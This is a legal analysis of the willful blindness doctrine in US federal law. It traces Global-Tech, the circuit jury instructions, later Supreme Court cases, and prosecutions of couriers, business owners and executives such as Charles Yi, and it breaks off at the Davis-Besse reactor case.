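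His procedural complaint was that the Court appeared to have endorsed willful blindness "for all federal criminal cases involving knowledge" without hearing from the criminal defense bar. The objection is serious because the parties were appliance makers arguing about money, and neither had much reason to think about what the definition would mean for a defendant facing prison. Defense lawyers might have pointed out that the appeals courts' tests differed, or asked for an express exception for defendants who believed the contrary. But most of their clients were already subject to the doctrine, sometimes in a looser form, and a test that requires both belief in a high probability and deliberate actions gave those clients something new to rely on.

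Kennedy also thought the doctrine was unnecessary because jurors usually infer knowledge from conduct, and an attempt to avoid evidence may itself suggest that the person knew. He believed the majority assumed that knowledge requires certainty, when the law often treats a well-founded belief that something is probably true as knowledge. Perhaps a jury could have found from the facts Alito listed that Pentalpha actually knew. But the trial transcript ran to more than 1,000 pages, and Kennedy would have sent the case back for the court of appeals to review it.

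This last argument narrows the gap between the two opinions. If someone who avoids confirming "what he already believes with good reason to be true" can have actual knowledge, Kennedy would let juries convict many of the people whom the majority called willfully blind. The difference matters most for a defendant who the jurors think was suspicious but not convinced. The majority would hold him responsible if he thought the fact highly probable and took steps to avoid learning it, but Kennedy apparently would not.

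### The test in criminal trials

Federal appeals courts have applied the two-part test to criminal cases, as Kennedy expected, but many have treated it as a restatement of the standard they already used. In *United States v. Goffer* (2013), an insider-trading appeal, the Second Circuit said that *Global-Tech* described existing law and did not change it.

The D.C. Circuit had the clearest doubts about the doctrine. In *United States v. Alston-Graves* (2006), its judges questioned whether a person who intentionally avoids knowing something can act "knowingly". Alito acknowledged the decision as a "possible exception" to the general acceptance of the doctrine but did not discuss its reasoning. The D.C. Circuit could still point out that *Global-Tech* was a patent case, but it would struggle to reject a criminal doctrine that eight justices had called "well established".

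Jury instructions vary by court. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance* (current in August 2026), allows jurors to find that a defendant acted knowingly if he was "aware of a high probability" of the fact and "deliberately avoided learning the truth", but not if he actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The Sixth Circuit's ostrich instruction has similar requirements and also warns about carelessness, but it has no separate sentence about contrary belief. A defense lawyer there would have to argue that a man who sincerely believed his suitcase held no drugs cannot also have been aware of a high probability that it did.

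| | High probability | Avoidance | Contrary belief | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02(7) | Required | Not required | Express exception | Not mentioned |
| *Global-Tech* | Required | "Deliberate actions" | Not in the test | Not enough |
| Ninth Circuit | Required | "Deliberately avoided" | Express exception | Not enough |
| Sixth Circuit | Required | Deliberately closed his eyes | Not mentioned | Not enough |

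The Ninth Circuit's instruction now covers both points that Kennedy had found missing in *Jewell*, high probability and contrary belief. The official comment traces the wording to *Jewell* and *United States v. Heredia* (2007) and never cites *Global-Tech*, perhaps because the drafters saw no conflict between that wording and *Global-Tech*. But the instruction's "deliberately avoided" is a little looser than *Global-Tech*'s "deliberate actions", since a person can avoid something by doing nothing.

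The model text also contains more than circuit law requires. In *Heredia*, the Ninth Circuit held that an instruction must at least cover "suspicion and deliberate avoidance". It overruled earlier cases to the extent that they required more, and the government does not have to prove that the defendant wanted to prepare a defense. A judge may add explanation to suit the facts, but usually does not have to, even if the defendant asks for it.

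Prosecutors often argue that the defendant knew a fact or, failing that, was willfully blind to it. Both cannot be true, because a person cannot avoid learning what he already knows. Under *Heredia*, the judge must decide whether the jury "could rationally find willful blindness" after rejecting the evidence of actual knowledge. If so, the judge may instruct the jury on both theories.

Suppose a courier's friend testifies that he told the courier about the drugs. The courier testifies that nobody told him anything, but admits that he thought the parcel probably contained drugs and turned down a chance to look inside. The jurors might disbelieve the friend and still have good evidence of willful blindness from the courier's own testimony, so the judge may instruct them on both actual knowledge and willful blindness. Now suppose the friend's testimony is the only evidence of what the courier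 thought. Jurors who reject it have no basis for finding that he suspected drugs or avoided finding out. If the judge still gave an instruction on willful blindness, the jurors could take it as permission to convict him for not being careful enough.

The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to health care fraud in *United States v. Hong* (2019). It repeated that the government cannot know which version of the facts jurors will believe, and that jurors may accept only some of a side's evidence. The prosecution can therefore ask for instructions on two "mutually exclusive" possibilities. But the judge may still refuse the willful blindness instruction, even when the evidence would support it. The court has also approved the instruction in a conspiracy case, in a case about chemicals that resemble banned drugs, and in *United States v. Yi* (2013), which involved asbestos in a condominium building's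 ceilings.

### What the Supreme Court has said since

The Court returned to the subject in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L. P.* (2022). Unicolors had registered the copyright in 31 fabric designs with a single application, which the rules did not allow. The registration was still valid unless Unicolors had included inaccurate information "with knowledge that it was inaccurate". The Court read this to require actual awareness of both the facts and the law, so an honest legal mistake would not invalidate a registration. H&M objected that copyright holders could now claim ignorance. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that courts need not believe them, and that "willful blindness may support a finding of actual knowledge" in civil cases.

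Breyer's opinion is not entirely consistent on this point. He had earlier observed that another section of the Copyright Act lists "deliberate ignorance" separately from actual knowledge. He treated the absence of such language as a sign that Congress meant "knowledge" in its ordinary sense, which would seem to leave out willful blindness. His phrase "support a finding" might mean that willful blindness is only evidence from which a court can infer actual knowledge, which would be close to Kennedy's position, or that it counts as knowledge, as *Global-Tech* held. Breyer cited *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a pensions case, but the Court had said there only that its decision did not prevent defendants from arguing that willful blindness supports such a finding.

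Congress sometimes defines "knowingly" in the statute. The False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money, defines it to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and recklessness. In the Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging public health programs that would pay no more than a "usual and customary" price. According to their evidence, one of the chains, Safeway, charged $10 for 94 percent of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug between 2008 and 2012, but reported prices as high as $108. The lower court had ruled for the chains because an honest person could have read "usual and customary" their way. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that whether the chains acted knowingly depends on what they believed when they submitted the claims.

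That focus on actual belief fits well with *Global-Tech*, but *SuperValu*'s definition of deliberate ignorance under the False Claims Act does not. It covers people who are aware of a "substantial risk" that their statements are false and intentionally avoid checking. *Global-Tech* requires awareness of a high probability and treats awareness of a substantial risk as recklessness. The difference hardly matters under the Act, where recklessness is enough for liability, but it would matter a great deal if a court applied *SuperValu*'s definition in a criminal case that requires proof of knowledge.

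Four days after the *SuperValu* decision, the government cited it in a False Claims Act lawsuit against the insurer Cigna in a Tennessee federal court. Cigna was asking the judge to dismiss the case and had argued that the rules it was accused of breaking were ambiguous. In the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), the government replied that ambiguity alone could no longer protect a company that had believed its claims were false.

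In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court limited the usefulness of willful blindness without mentioning it. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices linking subscribers' accounts to copyright infringement, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion because Cox had kept serving known infringers. The Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that "mere knowledge" is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Willful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, so it cannot help a plaintiff or prosecutor who would lose even with proof of actual knowledge.

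Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected a knowledge-based test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept a role for knowledge. She pointed out that the common law sometimes infers intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will use it to shoot a person. But she agreed that Cox was not liable, because the notices showed which connection was used to infringe but not who used it.

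*Cox* may also cast doubt on *Global-Tech* in patent law. Thomas wrote that the copyright rules "track" those for patents, and that inducing patent infringement requires "an affirmative intent that the product be used to infringe". *Global-Tech* had held that the patent inducement provision requires knowledge and that willful blindness satisfies that requirement. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, criticize the majority for creating potential uncertainty about this kind of liability across intellectual property law. *Cox* does not change how prosecutors prove knowledge under criminal statutes that require it.

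## When does not looking count as deliberate avoidance?

In *Global-Tech*, Justice Alito required "deliberate actions" to avoid learning a fact, but he did not say whether failing to ask a question could be one. Appeals courts disagree about that and about whether the defendant's reason matters, and most close cases depend on one of these two points. A courier, for example, might leave a suspicious parcel shut so that he can deny knowing what is in it, or only because opening it would make him late.

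### A landlord and a money courier

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, was part owner of two houses in a Chicago suburb. In the fall of 1982 a bookmaker he knew asked to rent one of them for a friend who had recently divorced. A gambling ring used the house to take bets by telephone from November until the following July, and an aide to the head of the ring often paid the rent. The house was a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work, so he could easily have driven past to check on it, but he didn't. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer knowledge from "suspicion and indifference to the truth", and they convicted him of helping to run the gambling business.

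In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the trial judge should not have given the ostrich instruction. Posner pointed out that the ostrich of popular belief buries its head in order not to see, which is more than carelessness. Janis would have been an ostrich if the house had stood on his usual route and he had changed his route to avoid it. But he had only "failed to display curiosity" and had done nothing to stop the truth from reaching him. Posner's example of real avoidance was a drug dealer who stayed away from the handovers, or pretended during them to be busy under the hood of his car. The court ordered a new trial for Janis, even though Posner saw plenty of evidence that he had actually known.

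Posner (2015), in *United States v. Roberto Macias*, drew the same line for a man who moved money. After a conviction for smuggling migrants into the United States, Macias moved back to Mexico and started a bus company. In 2007 a drug cartel member offered him generous pay to help get cash out of the United States. Macias testified that the recruiter told him the money came from smuggling people, and that he never asked what was being smuggled. A jury convicted him of conspiring to distribute cocaine, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years.

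Posner found no evidence that Macias had tried to avoid learning the truth. If someone in the cartel had offered to tell him what it smuggled and he had replied "I don't want to know", that would have been avoidance. But probably no one offered, because Macias did not need to know. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could find knowledge if he "deliberately avoided the truth", but not if he "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". Posner saw a tension between the two statements, and he took the second to mean that Macias had no duty to inquire. The jurors might have decided that Macias actually knew, because a federal agent had testified that the sums were far larger than people smuggling brings in. But they might instead have convicted him just for not being curious enough, so the court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial on that charge.

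### Courts that accept a failure to investigate

Other appeals courts have upheld convictions of people who avoided the truth only by failing to look for it. Antoinette Florez's ex-husband was running a real estate fraud and could not open a bank account in his own name. She worried that he would do "something funny" with an account, but she opened one for him and gave him the checkbook. In February 2002 a lender wired $115,095.52 into it for a mortgage he had made up, and the same day he told her he wanted to take out $100,000 in cash. They collected it the next day in hundred-dollar bills, which she carried out of the bank in her purse and gave to him.

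Florez received an 18-month sentence for helping to launder the money. In *United States v. Florez* (2004), Judge Wollman of the Eighth Circuit applied a standard that Justice Alito later quoted in a footnote, which covers a person who "intentionally failed to investigate" signs of crime. Wollman concluded that, given the cash withdrawal and her earlier worry, a jury could find that if Florez did not know about the fraud, "it was only because she chose not to investigate".

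In *U.S. v. Buckley* (1991), the Sixth Circuit upheld jury instructions saying that a person cannot avoid knowledge by failing to investigate when he has "facts which cry out for investigation". The jury had convicted Paul Buckley over asbestos that escaped during a demolition project. The trial judge limited the instructions by requiring that Buckley "consciously" avoided investigating and by telling jurors to acquit if he actually believed there was no asbestos. Buckley argued that the instructions as a whole made the crime one of strict liability, with no mental element. He did not attack the phrase about investigation directly, so the decision supports it somewhat less strongly than it would if he had.

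In the Ninth Circuit, not looking can still count as deliberate avoidance after *Global-Tech*, although that decision's phrase "deliberate actions" might seem to exclude cases like *Florez* and *Buckley*, which came before it. In *USA v. Sergio Ramos-Atondo*, Gould (2013) quoted the two-part test and then wrote that "a failure to investigate can be a deliberate action". Border agents had caught several men waiting in dark clothes on a California beach before dawn, ready to unload an open boat that was coming in without lights. The agents later recovered more than 740 pounds of marijuana from the boat. The defendants argued, much as Macias did, that they could have believed they were smuggling people. Gould replied that jurors could infer that the men on the beach chose not to ask why they were unloading packages in the dark, and that the man on the boat chose not to examine the packages.

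The evidence of suspicion was stronger than in *Macias*. An accomplice testified that he had told two of the men the job involved marijuana. The man on the boat had been convicted for an earlier voyage with more than fifteen migrants aboard, whereas this boat carried a crew of two and some packages. But the cases are nearly identical on avoidance, since the defendants in both simply did not ask.

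The Ninth Circuit has applied the same reasoning in shorter, unpublished decisions. In *United States v. Gerardo Galvez-Machado* (2016), strangers had offered a man $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat, and he rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach at midnight. A year later, the Ninth Circuit (2017) considered the case of Nava, who had agreed to carry wheels of cheese a few blocks across the Mexican border and then return them to the person who had just given them to him. The cheese contained methamphetamine, and the court held that a jury could treat Nava's failure to investigate as deliberate action.

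### Why smugglers do not ask questions

Judge Pierre Leval gave the fullest defense of this broader approach in a concurring opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Fofanah* (2014), a case about stolen cars bound for Guinea. The court held only that any mistake in giving the instruction was harmless. Leval argued that words like "consciously" and "deliberately" describe a state of mind and do not require any particular act. He imagined a drug dealer who pays a man $5,000 to take an ordinary-looking package to someone in a Dodgers cap standing by a blue Audi in a parking lot. The dealer has no reason to say what is inside, and the courier knows not to ask. If prosecutors had to prove an affirmative step, such as the courier saying he did not want to be told, the most careful criminals would go free.

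Leval thought Alito had misdescribed the law in *Global-Tech*, because none of the twelve appeals court opinions in Alito's footnote required that the defendant take action to avoid learning the fact. Leval may be right about those earlier cases, but that gives a lower court little reason to disregard the Supreme Court's words.

Leval's example also helps the other side a little. If everybody in the drug trade understands what such packages contain, jurors can conclude that the courier actually knew and convict him without relying on willful blindness. If they are unsure what he understood, they can't infer much from his silence, because an ignorant courier would have kept quiet too.

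The broader approach also weakens the deliberate-avoidance requirement. Anyone who thinks a fact highly probable and goes ahead without checking has, in a sense, chosen not to check. If that is enough, the requirement excludes almost no one except people who had no chance to check, and the two-part test becomes nearly the same as the *Model Penal Code*'s, which requires only the high-probability belief. Leval was content to rely mainly on that belief to protect careless people from conviction, but Posner was not, because he feared that jurors who heard that a man had failed to ask would convict him for negligence.

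### "An effort of will"

Posner had left room for a middle position in *Giovannetti*, where he wrote that avoidance can be mental as well as physical, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was an earlier defendant, Josefik, who must have believed that some scotch was stolen but resolutely refused to find out for sure. Such an effort can't be observed, because a man who suppresses a question behaves exactly like one who never thinks of it.

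By 2015 Posner no longer liked the phrase. In *Macias* he wrote that it sounded like a "judge playing psychologist", and admitted having used it himself. But he kept part of the idea, accepting that in some circumstances a failure to ask questions is "unnatural", a "ducking of responsibility" or a breach of duty, and may then amount to evasive action. This did not apply to Macias, because his job was to move the money and did not require him to know where it came from. Later Seventh Circuit decisions have relied heavily on the exception for such failures to ask.

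Nikolay Tantchev ran a trucking business in Chicago and, as a sideline, arranged container shipments for other people. Customers loaded the containers at his warehouse, and he filled out the customs forms based on what they told him. In early 2011, customs officers found stolen cars in three containers bound for Mongolia. He had declared the contents of two as mining machinery, but they held a Mercedes and two Lexuses. Tantchev testified that he never looked inside because he did not want to be liable for damaged goods. He took great care over the loads in his trucking business, where he was liable.

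The defendant in *United States v. Tantchev* (2019) was careful with one kind of cargo and incurious about another, perhaps because he suspected something about the second. Judge Daniel Manion held that the jury could "draw a negative inference from that change in behavior", though he called the evidence "very close" and added that the law does not require every defendant to act like Curious George. Tantchev's explanation was that he was liable for the first kind of cargo and not the second. If true, this weakens the inference, because it gave him an ordinary business reason to inspect only the first and accounts for the whole difference, but the jurors did not have to believe him.

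Three years later Manion (2022), in *United States v. William Mikaitis*, had an easier case. Mikaitis, a hospital doctor, let a man with no medical license use his federal drug registration to run a weight-loss clinic. Over about two years the clinic used it to order more than 530,000 pills. Mikaitis came in once a week to collect $1,750 in cash and review four to eight patient charts. He used a side door, went straight to the office and, by his own account, "didn't look anywhere in the clinic". A nurse practitioner there quit after two days because she realized what was happening.

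Some of this was physical avoidance of the kind Posner had wanted in *Giovannetti*, though the defense lawyer pointed out that nothing showed Mikaitis had ever changed his route. Mikaitis had also redirected the drug shipments away from his office, where he would have seen how large they were. But Manion also relied on Mikaitis's failure to ask who was dispensing the pills or what had happened to the previous doctor. As the physician whose license was at stake, Mikaitis had "heightened obligations to inquire".

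### Asking the wrong people

The Seventh Circuit went further on August 27, 2026, in *United States v. Carrie Musselman*. Musselman, a chiropractor in Illinois, had expanded her practice into general medicine and billed Medicare improperly in three ways. The most lucrative involved a pain-relief device that her staff stuck on or behind patients' ears, where it stayed for about a week. She billed it under a code for surgically implanted devices. Each device cost the practice $500 or less, took five to ten minutes to attach, and brought in $6,500 on average, for a total of about $1.6 million.

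Six employees separately told Musselman they were concerned about the code. She told one of them to "stay in [his] lane" and threw away research that another had given her. She did ask some questions, though. After a nurse practitioner sent her an article suggesting that Medicare would not cover the device, she wrote to the manufacturer that she was worried about committing fraud. The manufacturer referred her to a consultant who did work for the company, and who said the code was correct. But the same article had warned that the device's sales representatives' claims about billing codes were mostly false, and a consulting firm Musselman had hired had told her not to rely on vendors for coding decisions.

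After a 13-day trial, the jurors convicted her of health care fraud and five counts of wire fraud, and acquitted her of seven other charges. The judge sentenced her to 20 months in prison and ordered her to repay more than $2 million. On appeal, she argued that someone who asks for advice is not deliberately avoiding the truth. She said that at worst she had trusted the wrong consultants and supervised her billing clerk badly, which is negligence.

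Judge Maldonado accepted for the sake of argument that the evidence of physical avoidance was thin, but held that the evidence of psychological avoidance was enough. Musselman owned the business, oversaw the billing and had seen many warning signs, so she had a heightened obligation to investigate. She could not protect herself by taking steps that were "obviously not going to produce real answers". She could have called Medicare or paid an independent coding expert. According to Maldonado, asking an obviously unreliable source while ignoring better ones goes beyond recklessness.

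She distinguished the cases of two earlier defendants who had won on this point. Ciesiolka had made several genuine attempts to confirm the age of someone he was talking to online, and had no other way to find out. Pierotti had not asked a lawyer whether he could legally buy a gun, but the court considered asking one "above-and-beyond behavior" for an ordinary buyer.

The decision is right that asking someone who has every reason to give a comforting answer is an action, and that it can be a way to avoid a better answer. Pentalpha did something similar in *Global-Tech* when it hired a lawyer but withheld the fact he most needed. The source of Musselman's heightened obligation is less clear. The trial judge had told the jurors, as in *Macias*, that they could not find knowledge just because she "failed to make an effort to discover the truth". The worry is that if a business owner must still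 ask the obvious questions, jurors may convict her for being a bad manager. Maldonado's better argument was about what Musselman herself thought. If the code looked absurd to her employees, it probably looked absurd to an experienced chiropractor too.

The results in both *Musselman* and *Tantchev* also depended on a deferential standard of review. The appeals court viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to the government and asked only whether giving the instruction was within the trial judge's discretion. The trial judge in *Musselman* had called that decision "a close call". Another judge could have refused the instruction on the same facts, and the appeals court might well have upheld that too.

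### Departures from normal practice

One way to reconcile most of these decisions is to ask whether the defendant departed from his own normal practice or that of others in his line of work. Landlords do not usually drive past their houses to check on the tenants, and a man paid to move cash does not usually investigate its source, so Janis and Macias did nothing unusual. Gun buyers also seldom consult lawyers. Tantchev, however, departed from his own practice of checking his loads. Doctors normally find out who is handing out drugs under their registration, and a clinic owner whose staff keep telling her that a code is wrong would normally check with somebody who isn't selling the product. *Buckley* probably fits as well, because anyone supervising a demolition involving asbestos must follow federal work standards.

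No judge in these cases stated this as a rule, and it does not explain all of them. Florez had no trade with normal practices to depart from, though most people would ask a few questions before carrying $100,000 out of a bank for an ex-husband they distrusted. The Ninth Circuit's beach cases fit worst, because smugglers normally keep quiet. Those convictions make more sense under an idea Leval quoted from an earlier Second Circuit case: a situation may be so "overwhelmingly suspicious" that failing to question it is enough to prove avoidance.

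A departure from the defendant's own habits is better evidence of deliberate avoidance than a departure from the habits of his trade. If a shipper always opens his crates but leaves one shut, that is some evidence of what he was thinking. If other shippers open their crates and he never has, he may just be careless, and punishing him comes close to punishing negligence. But relying on a defendant's own habits gives people an incentive never to inspect anything, because a prosecutor then has no careful habits to contrast with their behavior on the day. A trade may also have no settled practice to compare the defendant with, as in a new industry such as AI, or may have a bad one that everyone follows.

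### The last exit before the checkpoint

Carmen Heredia was driving from Nogales to Tucson, Arizona, in her aunt Belia's car when the Border Patrol stopped her at a checkpoint. Her two children, her mother and another aunt were with her. An agent noticed a strong smell of perfume, and a second agent found 349.2 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, surrounded by dryer sheets.

Heredia had noticed a "detergent" smell before they left Nogales and had asked Belia about it. Belia said she had spilled fabric softener in the car a few days earlier, but Heredia did not believe her. Heredia's mother was visibly nervous and was carrying a lot of cash, although she had no job. Heredia admitted at trial that all this made her suspect drugs, but she said she became suspicious only after passing the last freeway exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over and look.

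The trial judge gave the jurors an earlier version of the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, which did not mention a defendant's reasons for staying ignorant. On appeal, the defendant argued that the instruction should also have required the jurors to find that she stayed ignorant so that she would have a defense if the police caught her. Otherwise, she said, the law would punish people who fail to investigate because investigating is unsafe or impractical.

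She had some support for this. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), Judge Alex Kozinski traced the motive requirement to a 1977 dissent by Anthony Kennedy, which several later panels of the Ninth Circuit had followed. The Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits had adopted it too, the Tenth in the case of Delreal-Ordones, the train passenger with methamphetamine in his suitcase. (The Eighth Circuit has not applied it consistently, since the formula in *Florez* does not mention escaping prosecution.)

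Kozinski, writing for ten of the fifteen judges, rejected the requirement. He reasoned that a willfully blind person already has enough information to count as knowing a fact, and that his reason for not confirming it does not change how much information he has. An innocent motive therefore does not negate knowledge, just as it does not negate the other elements of a crime.

But Kozinski did not make reasons wholly irrelevant. He wrote that a deliberate choice is one a person has fully considered, so a choice influenced by "coercion, exigent circumstances or lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. If the jurors had believed Heredia's whole story, they should have acquitted her, but they did not have to believe it. They might have thought that she became suspicious when Belia gave her the unconvincing answer, or at some point on the road while there was still an exit ahead. They might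 also have believed her about the exit but not about why she kept driving.

The exception does not fit easily with the argument for dropping motive. A driver who has enough information to count as knowing about the drugs has it whether or not it is safe to stop. Danger can matter only if the law also blames her for choosing not to look, and if that choice matters, it is fair to ask why she made it.

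A defendant may also have trouble benefiting from the exception. Kozinski wrote that the trial judge could have told the jurors that a failure to investigate out of concern for safety was not deliberate. But Heredia had not asked for that instruction, and the judge could have refused to give it anyway.

### Kleinfeld's objection

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld thought the majority had created a duty to investigate other people's crimes, which Congress had never imposed. He gave the example of a man who is driving his mother, "a child of the sixties", on a Thanksgiving weekend trip and thinks she has marijuana in her suitcase. Kleinfeld asked whether the man must go through her clothes. Nothing stops him from searching the suitcase, so he could not cite coercion or an emergency as his reason for not looking. Kleinfeld was also not sure what a "meaningful" choice was or how a judge would explain it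 to a jury.

He made the same point about FedEx, which surely carries drugs sometimes and could open every package. It doesn't, because it wants to save time and money and avoid offending customers. Kleinfeld thought the majority's rule would apparently make FedEx a felon. He would have required jurors to find that a defendant chose not to confirm the fact in order to "be able to deny knowledge if apprehended", which is close to Glanville Williams's definition.

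Kozinski had a good answer about FedEx. A company that knows a tiny share of its packages contain drugs lacks the required belief that any particular package is highly likely to contain them. If one package leaked white powder and the company ignored it, Kozinski thought the company could properly be liable. This answer does not resolve the suitcase example, because the son may think it very likely that his own mother has marijuana with her. Under the majority's rule, if he carries the bag, he seems to be guilty of knowingly possessing the marijuana unless he looks inside or sincerely believes the bag contains no drugs.

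Kleinfeld nevertheless voted to uphold Heredia's conviction, because her lawyer had not asked the trial judge for a motive requirement and there was evidence that would have satisfied one. For example, Heredia knew that she would pass through a checkpoint, and she never asked her mother or her aunt whether there were drugs in the car. Judge Susan Graber and three colleagues dissented. They would have overruled *Jewell*, partly because it imposed a duty to investigate that is not in the drug statute.

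### When looking is costly, slow or dangerous

A third position, which the judges in *Heredia* did not discuss, falls between these two. The Seventh Circuit requires behavior "intended to shield" the defendant from confirmation of his suspicion, in Posner's words in *Macias*. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Elvia Adilene Ibarra-Sanchez* (2019) refers to a person who fails to inquire "intending to remain ignorant". The defendant must have wanted not to know, but he need not have been thinking about a future trial, and might instead have wanted to keep earning the money with an easier conscience.

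The table compares how these views would probably apply to a person who thinks a fact highly probable and does not check it.

| Reason for not checking | *Heredia* majority | Seventh Circuit's wording | Kleinfeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking was dangerous | Not willfully blind, if the danger left no real choice | Not willfully blind | Not willfully blind |
| Checking was slow or costly | Willfully blind | Probably not willfully blind | Not willfully blind |
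| Preferred not to know | Willfully blind | Willfully blind | Not willfully blind |
| Wanted to be able to deny it | Willfully blind | Willfully blind | Willfully blind |

Under the *Model Penal Code*, all four people would count as knowing. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court did not clearly favor any of the other views. Its phrase "deliberate actions to avoid learning" suggests that ignorance must be the aim, which is closest to the Seventh Circuit's wording. Alito treated Pentalpha's apparent wish to deny knowledge as evidence of avoidance, not as a separate requirement.

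The difference matters most when a defendant says he didn't look because of the cost, which is the explanation a business is most likely to give. Suppose the jurors had believed that Tantchev thought his containers very probably held stolen cars, but that he left them shut only to avoid liability for damage. Under *Heredia* they could still convict him, because he freely chose not to look. Kleinfeld would have acquitted him. Under the Seventh Circuit's wording he should also be acquitted, since he was trying to avoid damage claims rather than to avoid learning about the cars.

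A defendant may have several reasons for not looking. A shipper might save money by not opening a crate and also be relieved not to see what is inside. None of these judges explained how large a part the guilty reason must play in the decision, and jurors usually have only the defendant's word for what his reasons were. Asking questions does not necessarily help a defendant. Ibarra-Sanchez testified that she had asked her fiancé about signs that he was dealing drugs and had accepted his explanations. The Eighth Circuit said that the jurors did not have to believe her, and that even if they did, they could still find that she meant to remain ignorant.

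## How has the doctrine worked against executives and safety managers?

Executives mostly learn about hazards from reports, test results and their staff rather than firsthand, so a prosecutor usually has to persuade jurors that an executive had a guilty reason for not reading a document or not asking a question. The cases most like a decision not to learn about a hazard involve asbestos in a condominium complex, a corroding nuclear reactor and zinc in a river.

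### The ceilings at Forest Glen

Charles Yi was chief executive of Millennium Pacific Icon Group, a California real estate company. In April 2004, after Yi and some colleagues had walked through Forest Glen, a 204-unit complex, the company bought it to sell as condominiums. Goodwin (2013) set out the evidence for the Ninth Circuit in *United States of America v. Charles Yi*. The project manager, Joseph Yoon, testified that during the walk-through Yi said the building was so old that there had to be asbestos in the ceilings. Yi's sister, who was also there, testified that she and Yi had assumed the same thing and decided not to touch the ceilings because asbestos would be costly to remove.

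The seller provided a binder containing two environmental reports, whose test results showed asbestos in the ceilings, and a plan for managing it. Yoon testified that he gave Yi the binder and told him what was in it. Another employee summarized the material at Yi's request, and Yoon said he typed the summary onto one page and gave it to Yi. Yi then told him to get a price for removing the asbestos. A contractor proposed $437,000, or about $2,100 a unit, and Yi turned it down because he thought he could sell the units without the work. He later rejected a bid to cover the ceilings with drywall for $1,800 to $2,800 a unit.

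Sales slowed in late 2005, and Yi decided to have the ceilings scraped and refinished. His contractor charged $1,500 a unit for the first ten, and testified that nobody had told him about the asbestos. The contractor's four or five workers wore simple white masks, carried the powder out in bags and wheelbarrows, and threw it into dumpsters. A state inspector found ceiling material blowing across walkways and driveways, and called the site one of the worst he had seen. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, the clean-up cost about $1.2 million, nearly three times the removal bid Yi had rejected.

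At trial, Yi testified that he did not remember the binder, had never read either environmental report, and did not believe there was asbestos in the ceilings. The company's insurer had tested material that had fallen from a ceiling, and Yi said that one of his managers told him the test was negative. The test had found 1 percent asbestos, and the employee who received the result denied telling Yi that the sample was clean.

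### A pattern of failing to read

The jury convicted Yi of five felonies, including conspiracy to violate the Clean Air Act. He argued on appeal that the evidence did not justify an instruction on willful blindness. Goodwin assessed that argument under the two-part test from *Global-Tech*.

Prosecutors could fairly easily establish that Yi believed there was a high probability of asbestos. Two witnesses had heard him talk about it on the walk-through, and he had 16 years of experience in property management. He said himself that the building's age and the look of its ceilings would have alerted anyone with that background. He also said that the supposedly negative test had reassured him. The jurors were free to disbelieve him, but if they had believed him, they would have had to acquit, because the judge had told them that a sincere belief that there was no asbestos ruled out knowledge.

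Deliberate avoidance was harder to prove, because no witness described Yi hiding the reports or telling his staff to keep bad news from him. Goodwin relied on "a deliberate pattern of failing to read documents", and much of the evidence for it came from Yi's own testimony. Besides the two reports, he said he had not read:

- the paragraph of the purchase offer that mentioned an environmental review
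- the environmental provision in a letter from KeyBank, his lender
- any part of the final loan agreement, which he signed
- an email listing an environmental report among the items needed for closing
- an email on the day of closing in which the bank asked for the asbestos plan.

Anyone might overlook one of these papers, but they are routine in a real estate purchase, and an experienced buyer would know roughly what each was for. If the jurors thought Yi already believed the ceilings contained asbestos, they could infer that he had missed the confirmation so many times on purpose. Goodwin added that they did not have to accept Yi's explanation that he was very busy and trusted his subordinates to read everything for him.

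The argument has a weakness, since a chief executive who reads nothing would leave the same documents unread without avoiding anything in particular. Yi's selective reading is better evidence of deliberate avoidance. He said he had read and complied with the deposit provision in the KeyBank letter, but not the environmental provision immediately before it, which lack of time hardly explains. Goodwin described this testimony but did not single it out in his reasoning, so a prosecutor could cite *Yi* against an executive whose neglect was less selective.

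It is also unclear how much the doctrine contributed to the verdict. If Yoon was telling the truth about the binder, the summary and the removal bid, Yi had actual knowledge. But Yoon had pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was awaiting sentencing, which gave jurors a reason to distrust him. Willful blindness let them set aside much of his testimony and convict on what Yi and his sister had said. Goodwin noted that relying on willful blindness alone would make no legal difference.

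The trial judge sentenced Yi to 48 months in prison, well below the 108 to 135 months that the federal guidelines recommended before reductions. The company's vice-president, who had pleaded guilty, received six months of home confinement.

### The reactor at Davis-Besse

David Geisen was an engineering manager at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. Operators there lower control rods into the reactor core through 69 tubes, called nozzles, in the reactor's steel lid. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes the steel if it leaks out. In early 2001, operators of a similar plant in South Carolina found a crack almost halfway around a nozzle. The only sign of it was a boric acid deposit smaller than a cubic inch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore wanted high-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by the end of the year.

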